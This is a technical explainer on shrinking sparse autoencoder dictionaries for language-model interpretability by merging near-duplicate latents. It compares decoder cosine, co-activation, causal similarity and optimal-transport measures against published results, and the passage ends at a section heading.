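# Compressing sparse autoencoder dictionaries by merging similar features, and checking that no distinct feature is lost

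## What an SAE dictionary contains and why people want to shrink it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a language model. It rewrites a vector from inside the model as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, called the SAE's dictionary, which can have tens of thousands of entries or more. This makes the vector easier to interpret, because a single direction often corresponds to something a person can name, such as plants or baseball, while a single neuron of the model usually responds to several unrelated things. Some directions in the dictionary are almost the same. Merging them would make the dictionary smaller, but whether a distinct feature would be lost depends on what each one does.

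### Inside an SAE

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, keeps one vector for every token (a word or a piece of a word) in the text. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. This running sum is called the residual stream, and the model predicts the next token from its final value. In GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, each vector has 768 numbers.

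A language model's activation vector seems to have too few dimensions for everything the model represents. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model stores many more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap somewhat. The overlap causes interference, but the interference stays small because only a few features are present at any one token. With this arrangement, no single coordinate of the vector means much by itself.

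An SAE is an attempt to undo this packing. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the standard form. Write $h$ for the activation vector. The SAE computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ turns $h$ into a much longer list of numbers, the bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ shifts each of them, and the activation rule $\sigma$ sets nearly all of them to zero, giving $z$. The decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ turns the few nonzero entries back into a vector of the original size, and adding a constant vector $b_{\text{dec}}$ gives $\hat{h}$. Training pushes $\hat{h}$ towards $h$. The original design also adds an L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the entries of $z$, which favours having few active entries. Training usually holds every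 column of the decoder at length one. Without that constraint, training could lower the penalty by shrinking $z$ and lengthening the columns to match, without making $z$ meaningfully sparser.

The oldest activation rule is ReLU, which replaces negative values by zero and leaves the rest alone. Newer SAEs mostly use one of these:

- TopK keeps the $k$ largest values for each token and zeroes the others; Barez and colleagues report common choices of $k$ between 32 and 150.
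- BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch of tokens, so that one token can have more active entries than another, and after training it switches to a single fixed threshold.
- JumpReLU passes a value through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold learned for that entry, and otherwise outputs zero.

One unit of the SAE is a latent, and the number of latents is the dictionary's width. Written latent by latent, the reconstruction is

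$$\hat{h} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i, \qquad \text{where } z_i \text{ comes from } e_i \cdot h + b_i.$$

Each latent has two parts. The encoder row $e_i$ and bias $b_i$ determine when the latent fires and how strongly. The decoder column $d_i$ is the direction the latent adds to the reconstruction. The equations don't require $e_i$ and $d_i$ to match.

Two latents can write the same direction but fire on different tokens. For example, one might fire on closing brackets in Python code and another on closing brackets in ordinary prose, while both write the direction that stands for "the bracket is now closed". Someone who compared only their decoder vectors would conclude that they were duplicates, but their encoders are separate detectors, and a researcher could use the first to find code. Merging the latents replaces their two encoder vectors and two decoder vectors with one of each.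 The new latent has to fire on both kinds of bracket, at a suitable strength for each, so the code detector is lost even if the reconstruction hardly changes. Two latents can also fire on the same tokens but write different directions.

With ReLU or JumpReLU, whether a latent fires depends on its own row, bias and threshold. With TopK, it also depends on how the other latents rank, so if a merge removes one latent from the top k, the next in rank fires instead. Merging two latents can therefore change whether a third fires on the same token.

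### Splitting, absorption and duplication

Near-identical directions get into a dictionary by several routes, and only some of them produce latents that are safe to merge.

Feature splitting occurs when a wider SAE, trained on the same activations, has several specific latents where the narrower SAE had one general latent. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent that fires on the word "bank" in both financial and geographical text, which may split into one latent for investment banks and another for river banks. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, measured a case in Pythia-160M, a small open language model. They trained dictionaries of 3,072 and 12,288 latents with their own method, which replaces the encoder with a separate optimisation for every token. One plant latent in the smaller dictionary had four counterparts in the larger one, for topics such as species,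 crops and flowers. The four mostly fired on different tokens, with pairwise overlaps between 0.11 and 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. In an ordinary ReLU SAE, the plant latent stayed almost the same at the larger width (cosine 0.95), so extra width does not split every latent.

Siblings from a split tend to have similar decoders, because each still carries the general meaning. Suppose a "plants" feature splits into "crops" and "flowers", and each sibling's decoder direction is the sum of a shared "plants" part and a private part, with the private parts at right angles to the shared part and to each other. If each private part is a third as long as the shared one, the cosine between the siblings is $1/(1 + 1/9) = 0.9$. Many researchers would treat a pair at 0.9 as redundant, even though the private parts may be what separates crops from flowers.

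Absorption also involves a general and a specific latent, but here the general one becomes unreliable because it fails to fire on some examples of its concept. A latent for "starts with S" should fire on the token "short". If the dictionary also has a latent for "short", firing both uses two active entries. The sparsity objective favours having the "short" latent write the S-direction along with its own meaning, which uses only one. The general latent then doesn't fire on "short". Barez and colleagues describe how to detect absorption with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise the concept directly from $h$. In their method, absorption is likely where the probe responds strongly, the general latent is off, and some other active latent points along the probe's direction. Absorption makes the two decoders more alike, so a similarity search may propose merging "starts with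 S" with "short", even though neither can replace the other.

Merging is attractive when a dictionary contains duplicates, meaning two or more latents that capture the same feature or nearly the same one. *Beyond Redundancy* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example from GPT-2. It labels the eight SAE latents most active on the word "apples" in a sentence about liking apples and hating oranges. Two of the eight are labelled "Apple/ios", for the company, even though the sentence is about fruit. Each label is based on only the five tokens that activated the latent most strongly, so two latents with the same label could still respond differently to other tokens.

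Barez and colleagues attribute duplicates in wide dictionaries to weak sparsity pressure, unbalanced training data and training runs that settle in a poor local optimum. To see how sparsity pressure can be too weak, suppose the activation has a component of length 3 along some direction $d$. One latent can write $3d$, with an L1 penalty of 3, or two latents that share the direction can write $1.5d$ each, with a total penalty of $1.5 + 1.5 = 3$. The reconstruction is also the same, so the L1 penalty does not push training to remove the second latent. Under TopK, the pair would use two of the $k$ places on one direction. A different latent in the second place could usually reduce the error further, so duplicates are at a disadvantage. They avoid this disadvantage if they fire on different tokens, because they then use only one place at a time. A wider dictionary has more latents left over once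 each common feature has one, and so more room for duplicates.

### How common near-duplicates are

Choi and colleagues provide the most usable counts, in a comparison of seven training methods. They trained SAEs on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small and of Pythia-160M, using 500 million tokens of web text. They tested three widths and three levels of sparsity, and ran each configuration with three random seeds.

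To count duplicates, they first set aside dead latents, which fire on fewer than one token in a million. They then group the remaining latents so that every pair in a group has a decoder cosine similarity above a threshold, and count each latent in a group of two or more as a duplicate. They do this at thresholds of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and average the four counts. They use this average to compute the "usable atom fraction" ("atom" is their word for a latent), which is the share of the dictionary that is neither dead nor duplicated.

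The table gives the duplicate counts for Pythia-160M with about 32 latents active per token. The percentages are each count divided by the width.

| Training method | 3,072 latents | 6,144 latents | 12,288 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 247 (8.0%) | 640 (10.4%) | 1,369 (11.1%) |
| TopK | 15 (0.5%) | 51 (0.8%) | 121 (1.0%) |
| BatchTopK | 13 (0.4%) | 44 (0.7%) | 108 (0.9%) |
| MP-SAE | 874 (28.5%) | 2,273 (37.0%) | 4,809 (39.1%) |

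MP-SAE picks latents one at a time, choosing whichever best explains what is still missing from the reconstruction. At the largest width, its usable fraction was 0.61, compared with 0.83 for ReLU and 0.99 for TopK.

The number of duplicates depends far more on the training method than on the width. At 12,288 latents, ReLU has about eleven times as many duplicates as TopK. The arithmetic of the L1 penalty would lead us to expect a difference in this direction, but the comparison does not isolate that cause. Duplicates also grow faster than the dictionary, and a fourfold increase in latents gave TopK eight times as many. Allowing more latents to be active on each token reduces duplicates. At 12,288 latents, the TopK count fell from 121 with 32 active latents per token to 50 with 64 and 19 with 128.

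Results for the newer designs were similar on GPT-2 Small. At the largest width, with about 32 latents active, TopK had 205 duplicates (1.7%) and BatchTopK had 288 (2.3%). The ReLU dictionary had a usable fraction of only 0.38, mainly because 7,243 of its 12,288 latents were dead; only 366 were duplicates. A low usable fraction is therefore not enough to show that a dictionary has many duplicates. Dead latents call for pruning (deletion without a replacement) because they contain nothing to merge.

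Only some SAE dictionaries are full of near-duplicates. In the TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries that Choi and colleagues trained on language models, fewer than one latent in forty was a duplicate on average, and that average includes pairs with a cosine similarity of only 0.6. The share above 0.9 can be no larger than the average and is probably well below it. However, the comparison leaves out JumpReLU, the activation function used in Gemma Scope, a large public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. It also stops at 12,288 latents, on models with fewer than 200 million parameters. The share of duplicates was still rising with width, so these results can't be extrapolated to a dictionary of 65,536 latents with much confidence.

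Duplication is almost built into one design, the mixture-of-experts SAE. It divides the dictionary into blocks, called experts, and a router selects which to use for each activation, so most of the dictionary needs no computation on a given token. The earlier version, the Switch SAE, uses only one expert at a time, so a feature that appears in text routed to several experts needs a latent in each of them. Xu and colleagues studied this on layer 8 of GPT-2 with 24,576 latents. They measured redundancy as the share of latents with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to at least one other latent. The share was high when one expert was used per activation and much lower with two or more. A further change, which amplifies the differences between an expert's encoder rows, more than halved the share in the setting with 16 active latents. In total, they claim a 99% reduction in redundancy compared with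 earlier mixture-of-experts SAEs. This figure is not an estimate of the proportion of duplicates in SAEs generally.

Choi and colleagues also have evidence that many duplicates are unnecessary for reconstruction. Without a safeguard against duplicates, their method produced 3,191 of them in a Pythia dictionary of 12,288 latents. When they added a penalty on similar latents that fire on the same token, the count fell to zero and the share of variance explained was 0.93, compared with 0.92 without the penalty. But they trained a new SAE with the penalty, so all the other latents could adjust. Merging latents in a finished dictionary doesn't let the others adjust unless someone retrains the SAE afterwards.

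### What a smaller dictionary would save

One reason to want fewer latents is the work of labelling them. A latent is a pair of vectors with no name. In the automated procedure that Xu and colleagues use, a program collects the passages that activate the latent most strongly, and a separate language model then judges whether new passages fit the same concept. This has to be done for each latent, so the work grows in proportion to the dictionary's width, and labelling duplicates repeats work already done. Any human checking grows at the same rate.

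Duplicates also make it harder to read circuits, the diagrams that trace how features in one layer lead to features in the next and finally to a prediction. If three latents represent the same feature, the diagram has three weak nodes instead of one strong one, and a cut-off for weak connections may delete all three. Duplicates can also make ablation less reliable. In this common test of whether a latent matters, a researcher removes the latent's contribution and looks for a change in the output. If a duplicate remains, the output may change little. Barez and colleagues note that a weak result can mean that redundant latents express the same concept, so a researcher who doesn't know about the duplicate could dismiss a feature that the model depends on.

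Smaller dictionaries also need less memory and computation. Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, has a residual stream 2,304 numbers wide. An SAE with 65,536 latents on that stream has $65{,}536 \times 2{,}304 = 150{,}994{,}944$ encoder weights and as many decoder weights, about 302 million in total. At two bytes per weight, it takes up about 600 megabytes. As Xu and colleagues point out, each SAE also belongs to one particular layer, so anyone who wants to study the whole model needs one for each. Twenty such dictionaries have about six billion weights, more than the model itself. Speed matters most when an SAE runs continuously as a monitor, and Barez and colleagues say small dictionaries can be preferable for that use.

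How much of this could merging recover? Each latent accounts for 4,608 weights. If 1% of the 65,536 latents were duplicates, as in the widest TopK dictionary for Pythia, that would be about 655 latents. Merging them in pairs removes about 328 of them and saves 1.5 million weights, or half of one percent of the total. Bigger groups would save more, but never more than 1%. At the ReLU rate of 11% the saving would lie between about 5% and 11%. For a modern dictionary, then, merging only the clear duplicates may tidy up the labels and the circuits, but it does very little for memory. Anyone who wants a dictionary of half the size has to merge latents that are merely similar, and those include the siblings from splits and the victims of absorption. (Training a narrower SAE from the start is another option, with losses of its own.)

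Shrinking an SAE dictionary does not shrink the language model, because the SAE is a separate tool for examining the model. Compressing the model itself would mean changing its weights, for instance by removing some or storing them less precisely, so that it runs faster or takes less space. The dictionary affects the model's predictions only when a researcher splices it in, replacing $h$ with the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ and running the remaining layers on $\hat{h}$.

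Splicing provides one of the two tests for any merge. With the compressed dictionary in place, the model's next-token predictions should stay as close to the originals as they were with the full dictionary. If they do not, the merge has lost information that the model uses.

The other question is whether researchers can still separate the features they could separate before the merge. For example, they may want to detect investment banks without also detecting river banks, or ablate one feature without affecting the other. Good average predictions can hide the loss of such a distinction. Suppose a latent fires on one token in 100,000, and removing it worsens the prediction on those tokens by 1 nat (the usual unit of prediction loss), which is a large error for a single token. Averaged over all the text, the damage is only 0.00001 nats, too small for an ordinary evaluation to detect. Researchers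 also have no complete list of true features to check against. Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random seeds often share fewer than half of their latents. Researchers can therefore only judge what a merge has removed by comparing the result with the original dictionary, latent by latent.

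## Choosing the measure of similarity

The measure of similarity determines which pairs of latents are candidates for merging. Two latents may have nearly the same decoder direction, fire on the same tokens, or have the same effect on the model's predictions. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, put these three comparisons into one mathematical form and worked out how they are related.

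### Three measures

Decoder cosine compares what two latents write. If every decoder column has length one, it is just the dot product of the two columns:

$$s_{\text{dec}}(j,k) = d_j \cdot d_k.$$

It is 1 when the directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

Co-activation compares when two latents fire. Write $z_j$ for the activation of latent $j$ and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the tokens of some chosen text. Then

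$$\rho(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_j z_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]\;\mathbb{E}[z_k^2]}}.$$

Activations are never negative, so co-activation lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 if the latents never fire on the same token, and 1 if their activations are always in the same proportion. If two latents each fire with strength 1 on 100 tokens, and 10 of those tokens are the same, their co-activation is $10/\sqrt{100 \times 100} = 0.1$.

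Unlike an ordinary correlation, this formula doesn't subtract each latent's average. Two unrelated latents that each fire on half of all tokens, always at the same strength, will score 0.5 by chance. If they each fire on one token in a thousand, the chance score is 0.001. A high co-activation score is therefore good evidence that two rare latents are similar, but weak evidence for latents that fire on nearly every token.

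Causal similarity compares what happens to the model's output when a researcher ablates each latent in turn. Let $F$ stand for the rest of the model, from the activation vector $h$ to the logits, the scores that the model converts into next-token probabilities. Ablating latent $j$ changes the logits by

$$\Delta_j = F(h - z_j d_j) - F(h),$$

and the causal similarity of two latents is

$$s_{\text{caus}}(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\Delta_j \cdot \Delta_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|\Delta_j\|^2\;\mathbb{E}\|\Delta_k\|^2}}.$$

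Causal similarity runs from −1 to 1. It is high only if ablating the two latents pushes the same logits in the same direction on the same inputs. The division removes any difference in effect size, so two latents can have a similarity of 1 even if one has ten times the effect of the other.

All three measures are cosines. Decoder cosine compares two vectors of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. Co-activation compares two long lists of activations, with one entry per token, and causal similarity compares two even longer lists of output changes.

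### Why decoder cosine does not predict co-activation

A pair of features can have any combination of the two, even in an SAE with no reconstruction error. Suvorikova and colleagues prove this with two small constructions.

Suppose each activation vector is $h = s\,g$, where $g$ is a fixed unit vector and the strength $s$ varies from token to token, sometimes below 2 and sometimes above. Latent 1 fires with strength $s$ when $s \le 2$, latent 2 fires with strength $s$ when $s > 2$, and both have decoder direction $g$. Exactly one of them fires on each token, and it writes $s\,g$, so the reconstruction is exact. Their decoder cosine is $g \cdot g = 1$, but their co-activation is 0 because the product of their activations, $z_1 z_2$, is zero on every token.

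For the reverse case, suppose $h = s\,(g_1 + g_2)$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are orthogonal. Both latents fire with strength $s$ on every token, one writing $g_1$ and the other $g_2$, so the reconstruction is again exact. The decoder cosine is $g_1 \cdot g_2 = 0$, but the co-activation is $\mathbb{E}[s^2]/\mathbb{E}[s^2] = 1$.

The weak-and-strong pair is idealised, because an ordinary ReLU unit doesn't switch off when its input grows. The bracket latents, one for code and one for prose, are a more natural example, as are the siblings from a clean split, which never fire together and so have a co-activation of 0. In the ideal split that Suvorikova and colleagues analyse, the co-activation between the old general latent and one of its specific successors is the square root of the successor's share of the general latent's energy (mean squared activation), so a successor with a quarter of the energy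 scores 0.5.

For reconstruction, a latent that fires with strength $s$ and writes $g$ could replace the weak-and-strong pair, and one that fires with strength $\sqrt{2}\,s$ and writes $(g_1+g_2)/\sqrt{2}$ could replace the pair at right angles. So a low score on one of these measures doesn't rule out a merge if the other score is close to 1 and a single encoder row can produce the combined activation. Merging does remove the ability to tell the two latents apart, and how much that matters depends on what the rest of the model does with each of them.

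### How causal similarity depends on the other two

Causal similarity combines firing and writing, and under a simplifying assumption it is exactly a product of the two. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of $F$, the matrix of rates at which each logit changes as each coordinate of $h$ changes. Assume for now that $F$ is linear apart from a constant, so that $J$ is the same for every input. Removing $z_j d_j$ from $h$ then changes the logits by $\Delta_j = -z_j\,J d_j$. The two minus signs cancel in the dot product, and the vectors $Jd_j$ and $Jd_k$ don't vary with the input, so they come out of the average:

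$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_j \cdot \Delta_k] = \mathbb{E}[z_j z_k]\;(J d_j \cdot J d_k), \qquad \mathbb{E}\|\Delta_j\|^2 = \mathbb{E}[z_j^2]\;\|J d_j\|^2.$$

Putting these into the definition gives

$$s_{\text{caus}}(j,k) = \rho(j,k)\cdot\cos(J d_j,\, J d_k).$$

Causal similarity is co-activation multiplied by the cosine of the two decoder directions after they have passed through the rest of the model.

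Causal similarity can't exceed co-activation in magnitude, because a cosine is at most 1 in magnitude. A pair with decoder cosine 0.95 and co-activation 0.1 therefore has a causal similarity between −0.1 and 0.1. A search that ranks pairs by decoder cosine would put this pair near the top, even though ablating one latent mostly affects different tokens than ablating the other.

That calculation does not use the figure of 0.95, because the rest of the model can change the angle between two directions. Let $u$ and $v$ be unit vectors at right angles, and let the two decoders point along $u + 0.16v$ and $u - 0.16v$. Their cosine is 0.95. If the later layers respond to $v$ but not to $u$, then $Jd_j$ and $Jd_k$ are exactly opposite, and with full co-activation the causal similarity is −1. Averaging the two decoders would keep $u$ and cancel $v$, the only part the later layers use. Conversely,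 two decoders at right angles have identical effects if $J$ sends them to the same vector.

In a real transformer, $J$ varies with the input, so the ceiling is less reliable than the simple case suggests. Suvorikova and colleagues replace $\rho$ with a weighted co-activation, which weights each token by how strongly the output responds there to each latent's direction. In the earlier example, two latents fire on 100 tokens each and have ten in common. Suppose the logits are ten times as sensitive to both directions on those ten tokens as on the others. The shared tokens contribute $10 \times 10 \times 10 = 1{,}000$ to the numerator, and each latent's own total is $1{,}000 + 90 = 1{,}090$, so the weighted co-activation is $1{,}000/1{,}090 \approx 0.92$, while the plain co-activation is still 0.1. A low plain co-activation is therefore good evidence of distinct effects only if the output is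 not unusually sensitive to the latents' directions on the shared tokens.

The Jacobian also describes small changes, while ablation removes the latent's whole contribution. The linear estimate leaves out the curvature of $F$, and the error can grow with the square of the activation, so it is worst where the latent fires most strongly. Suvorikova and colleagues prove a limit on this error, but it requires a bound on the curvature over the entire path from the original activation to the ablated one. They show that the curvature at the starting point isn't enough with the example $F(x) = x + Kx^3$ at $x = 0$, where the latent contributes 1. The slope is 1 and the second derivative is 0, so the linear estimate of the change is −1. The actual change is $-1-K$, so with $K = 10$ the estimate is too small by a factor of eleven.

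### Comparing dictionaries from different training runs

In the same paper, Suvorikova and colleagues measure how far SAEs trained from different random seeds agree. They give each dictionary one unit of weight and divide it among the latents in proportion to their energy. They then look for a way to move the weight from one dictionary's latents to the other's that keeps a total low, where each unit moved from $j$ to $k$ adds $2(1-\rho(j,k))$. This total is the discrepancy between the dictionaries, and it breaks down exactly into a contribution from each latent. The method can divide a latent's weight among several counterparts, so it doesn't force a one-to-one pairing when one SAE has split a feature and the other has not.

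Their most detailed experiment uses TinyStories-1M, a very small model trained on children's stories, and five TopK SAEs with only 64 latents each. With a cut-off of 0.7, about 1% of latents had a counterpart in another seed's dictionary when compared by decoder cosine. When compared by co-activation, 29% had one on stories about families and 31% on stories about animals. A threshold chosen for one measure therefore can't be reused for another.

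Correspondence can also be asymmetric. A latent from one seed, which fired mainly on words such as "mom" and "dad", sent 98.75% of its weight to a single latent from another seed. The two latents had almost the same top words, but that transfer made up only about 55% of what the second latent received, so the second latent evidently covered other things too.

Co-activation also depends on the text. In TinyStories-1M, the average discrepancy was 2.6% higher on family stories than on animal stories with the same SAEs. About 64% of that difference came from changes in how much energy each latent had, and the rest from changes in which latents fired together. The difference between topics was not clear in larger models. With ten seeds each on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M, its confidence interval included zero for all three.

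The result most relevant to compression is that rare or weak latents account for a substantial share of the discrepancy between seeds. For GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M, at widths of 3,072 and 6,144, Suvorikova and colleagues ranked the latents by energy on neutral text and divided them into groups with about 50%, 40% and 10% of the total. The top group was tiny (6 to 11 latents in GPT-2), and across the three models its latents often fired on punctuation and function words. It accounted for 16–29% of the discrepancy. The group with only 10% of the energy, which contains most of the dictionary, accounted for 28–40%.

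Those percentages have no confidence intervals, and part of the discrepancy comes from the method. To make the calculation stable, it adds a term that spreads each latent's weight over many counterparts. When Suvorikova and colleagues compared a Pythia SAE with an identical copy, less than 30% of the weight went from latents to their own copies, compared with around 80% for GPT-2. So the Pythia results in particular mix real disagreement with the effect of this term.

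These experiments compare training seeds and do not test merging, which would require replacing two latents with one and measuring the damage. The paper's causal results are also purely mathematical, since its experiments use co-activation, with decoder cosine for comparison. The experiments do strengthen the case against judging a compressed dictionary by averages alone, because total reconstruction error gives little weight to low-energy latents.

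### The case for and against decoder cosine

Most searches for duplicates nevertheless use decoder cosine, which researchers can calculate from the SAE's weights alone, without choosing a corpus, running the language model or ablating anything. Everyone with the same weights therefore gets the same result, which covers even latents too rare to appear in a sample of text. A high cosine, such as 0.7, also stands out clearly, because the typical cosine between two latents is about 0.036 in a wide dictionary on a 768-dimensional activation with directions spread as evenly as possible.

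Another reason to compare decoder directions is that a latent's decoder direction can be treated as what the latent represents. Zhang and Wang (2026) take this view in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, so they count nearly identical directions as redundant.

The most direct evidence against relying on decoder cosine similarity comes from *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026), a study of how features in one layer give rise to features in the next. Droste, Adriano and colleagues trained three SAEs on Pythia-160M: one on the residual stream after layer 7, one on the residual stream after layer 8, and one on the output of layer 8's MLP, the part of the layer that processes each token's vector separately. They looked for triples in which a layer 7 latent and an MLP latent together predict a layer 8 latent. They then ablated the MLP latent on tokens where it and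 the layer 7 latent were both active, and counted the effect as strong if the layer 8 latent's activation changed by at least two of its own standard deviations.

Of 262,735 candidate triples, 38,125 had a strong effect. In 88.0% of those, the layer 8 latent had a decoder cosine below 0.7 with both others, so a search with that cut-off would have missed them. A cut-off of 0.4 would still have missed 62.1%. On Gemma 3 4B, a larger model from Google, Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples and found 12,139 strong effects. Both cosines were below 0.7 in 53.6% of these and below 0.4 in 18.9%.

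When the MLP latent and the layer 8 latent had a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, ablation had a strong effect in 70.2% of cases, compared with 14.5% for all the candidates in Pythia. A high cosine was therefore a fairly reliable sign of a strong connection, but selecting by cosine missed many strong connections.

Part of the shortfall comes from how the test works. Ablating the MLP latent subtracts $z_u d_u$ from the residual stream, which changes the input to the layer 8 latent by $-z_u\,(e_t \cdot d_u)$, where $e_t$ is that latent's encoder row. The direct effect depends on an encoder row and a decoder column, so the cosine between two decoder columns is only a proxy for it, and a poor one whenever a latent's encoder and decoder point in different directions.

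The threshold for a strong effect may also be lower than it sounds. If the standard deviation covers all tokens, as the formula implies, then a latent that fires on one token in a thousand at a steady strength has a standard deviation of about 3% of that strength, and a change of 6% counts as strong. In a companion test, ablating the layer 7 latents changed the MLP latents by a median of 40.6 standard deviations, which seems unlikely unless the standard deviations were small compared with normal activations.

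This result is less relevant to merging than the headline figure suggests. Droste and colleagues tested whether one latent helps to produce another in a later layer, whereas merging depends on whether two latents in the same dictionary can replace each other. In their setting, cosine similarity failed mainly by being low for strongly connected latents. In a search for merges, a pair with a low cosine stays unmerged, which wastes some space but does no harm. The danger in merging is a pair with a high cosine but different functions, and the study did not count such pairs. It does establish that a latent's decoder direction is a poor guide to its role in the model's computation.

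### Comparing the contexts in which latents fire

Co-activation can also miss similar latents, because it requires them to fire on the same tokens. A latent for commas in English and one for commas in French score 0. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, instead compare the contexts in which latents fire, and count two contexts as close when the model's internal vectors for them are close.

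For each latent, they take the 500 tokens on which it fires most strongly and record the model's hidden state at each, meaning the activation vector there. They give each state a weight proportional to the latent's activation, scaled so that the weights add up to 1. A latent is now a cloud of weighted points. The distance between two latents is the least work needed to turn one cloud into the other:

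$$D(j,k) = \min_{\pi}\ \sum_{p,q} \pi_{pq}\,\|h_p - h_q\|,$$

where $\pi_{pq}$ is the weight moved from point $p$ of one cloud to point $q$ of the other, and all the weight has to be used up. This is the Wasserstein distance, also called the optimal-transport distance. If one latent has all its weight on a single state, and another has half of its weight there and half on a state 4 units away, the cheapest plan moves half a unit of weight over a distance of 4, and the distance is 2. (Suvorikova and colleagues use the same mathematics differently. They move weight between the latents of two dictionaries, while Cao and colleagues move it between the contexts of two latents.)

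Cao and colleagues intended their measure mainly for simplifying circuit diagrams. A diagram can have hundreds of latents from different layers, and researchers usually sort them by hand into groups with a shared meaning. To compare latents across layers, Cao and colleagues represent each token by its hidden states from all layers, joined end to end. They then calculate the distance between every two latents in the circuit and use a standard clustering procedure to join the nearest ones until the chosen number of groups remains.

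They tested the groups on circuits from 200 prompts. A language model read some of the latents in a group, described what they had in common, and then tried to pick out the group's other latents from a set in which half came from outside the group. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Grouping method | Gemma 2 2B, 50 latents into 5 groups | GPT-2 Small, 50 into 5 | Gemma 2 2B, 200 into 20 | GPT-2 Small, 200 into 20 |
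|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal transport | 0.605 | 0.688 | 0.640 | 0.737 |
| Decoder cosine | 0.519 | 0.690 | 0.552 | 0.718 |
| Distance between scaled decoder vectors | 0.549 | 0.557 | 0.620 | 0.720 |
| Grouping by a language model | 0.582 | 0.654 | not run | not run |

On Gemma, decoder cosine was hardly better than guessing for small circuits, and optimal transport clearly outperformed it at both sizes. On GPT-2, the two performed equally well for small circuits and similarly for large ones. The results may differ between the models because the GPT-2 SAEs encode the residual stream, which changes gradually from layer to layer, while the Gemma SAEs encode MLP outputs, which each layer computes afresh. The comparison puts decoder cosine at a disadvantage on both models because it involves directions from different layers. This disadvantage doesn't apply to two latents in one dictionary,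 because they write into the same space.

A smaller experiment within one layer is closer to what a merge requires. Gemma 2 2B has latents that take part in adding two digits, such as one that fires when the first number is 5. Cao and colleagues ran all 100 sums of two digits through the model and plotted when each latent fired, as an approximate ground truth for its role. Volunteers then compared the methods' matches for 100 latents without knowing which method had produced which match. They ranked the matches from optimal transport well above those from decoder cosine. The decoder-based methods tended to find another arithmetic latent, but not one with the same role.

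None of this shows that latents in a group are interchangeable, because grouping leaves every latent in place and the judges compared meanings, not predictions. Cao and colleagues did swap latents when they matched neighbouring layers of Gemma. A language model judged 58.6% of the optimal-transport matches to be similar in meaning, compared with 20.4% for decoder cosine. But when they replaced the original latents with their matches, the next-token loss differed by less than 0.0002 nats between the two methods. Average loss was nearly the same for good and bad matches, so it can't show that a match is good.

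The distance also doesn't depend on the latents' decoders, so two latents that fire on the same tokens in the same proportions have identical clouds and a distance of zero, even if their decoders are at right angles. And because nearby contexts count as nearly the same, a latent for crops and a latent for flowers may come out close together, even though they were meant to be kept apart. Cao and colleagues also acknowledge that straight-line distance between hidden states may be a poor measure of difference in meaning.

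### What each measure costs and which error it invites

The Gemma 2 2B dictionary of 65,536 latents has about 2.1 billion pairs. Calculating every decoder cosine takes roughly five trillion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds.

Measuring co-activation requires running the language model over a body of text. The remaining computation is small because it involves only latents that fire on the same token. With 64 active latents, each token adds 2,016 pairwise products. It is harder to get enough text. A latent that fires on one token in 100,000 will fire about 100 times in ten million tokens, and if a second latent fires on a tenth of those occasions, the two will fire together about ten times. In a simulation by Suvorikova and colleagues with a rare but influential type of document, 145 of 200 samples of 64 documents contained none of that type, and the 95%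 confidence intervals failed in all 145.

Exact causal similarity takes far more compute than the other measures. Each ablation reruns the later layers for one latent on one token, so ablating all 64 active latents on each of ten million tokens would take 640 million reruns. Testing only 1,000 shortlisted latents on 100 tokens each reduces this to 100,000. The Jacobian estimate takes less compute but has the errors already described.

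Optimal transport requires 250,000 distances for each pair of latents, which is infeasible for two billion pairs. Cao and colleagues first compare only the centres of the clouds, keep the 25 nearest candidates for each latent, and use a fast approximation of optimal transport on those. Their method would still require about 1.6 million full comparisons for this dictionary.

Researchers therefore tend to use decoder cosine to draw up a shortlist, then check it with a measure that takes more compute. This check can remove bad candidates but can't recover pairs that the shortlist left out.

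| Measure | Pairs it wrongly proposes | Pairs it wrongly passes over |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine | Latents that write alike but fire on different tokens for good reason, or whose small difference in direction matters to later layers | Latents that always fire together in proportion and write different directions |
| Co-activation | Latents that fire nearly everywhere and overlap by chance, or fire together with different effects | Duplicates that divide one feature's tokens between them |
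| Causal similarity | Latents with the same effect on the test text and different effects elsewhere | Duplicates that have the same effect on different tokens |
| Optimal transport between contexts | Latents that fire in similar contexts and write different things | Latents that write the same thing in very different contexts |

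## What experiments show about replacing one similar latent by another

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of merging. A researcher could run one by taking an SAE for a language model, merging every group of latents whose decoder cosine similarity is above a cut-off, and splicing the smaller dictionary into the model. They would then measure the rise in next-token loss and the KL divergence between the new and original predictions. Repeating this at cut-offs of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 would show where the damage starts. The closest published experiment is the swap that Cao and colleagues made between neighbouring layers, where good and bad matches gave almost the same average loss.

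The rest of the evidence is indirect. Researchers have moved latents between dictionaries of different widths, and they have separately ablated a latent and its nearest match to see whether the effects are similar. The most careful of these ablation experiments used image models.

### Swapping latents between dictionaries

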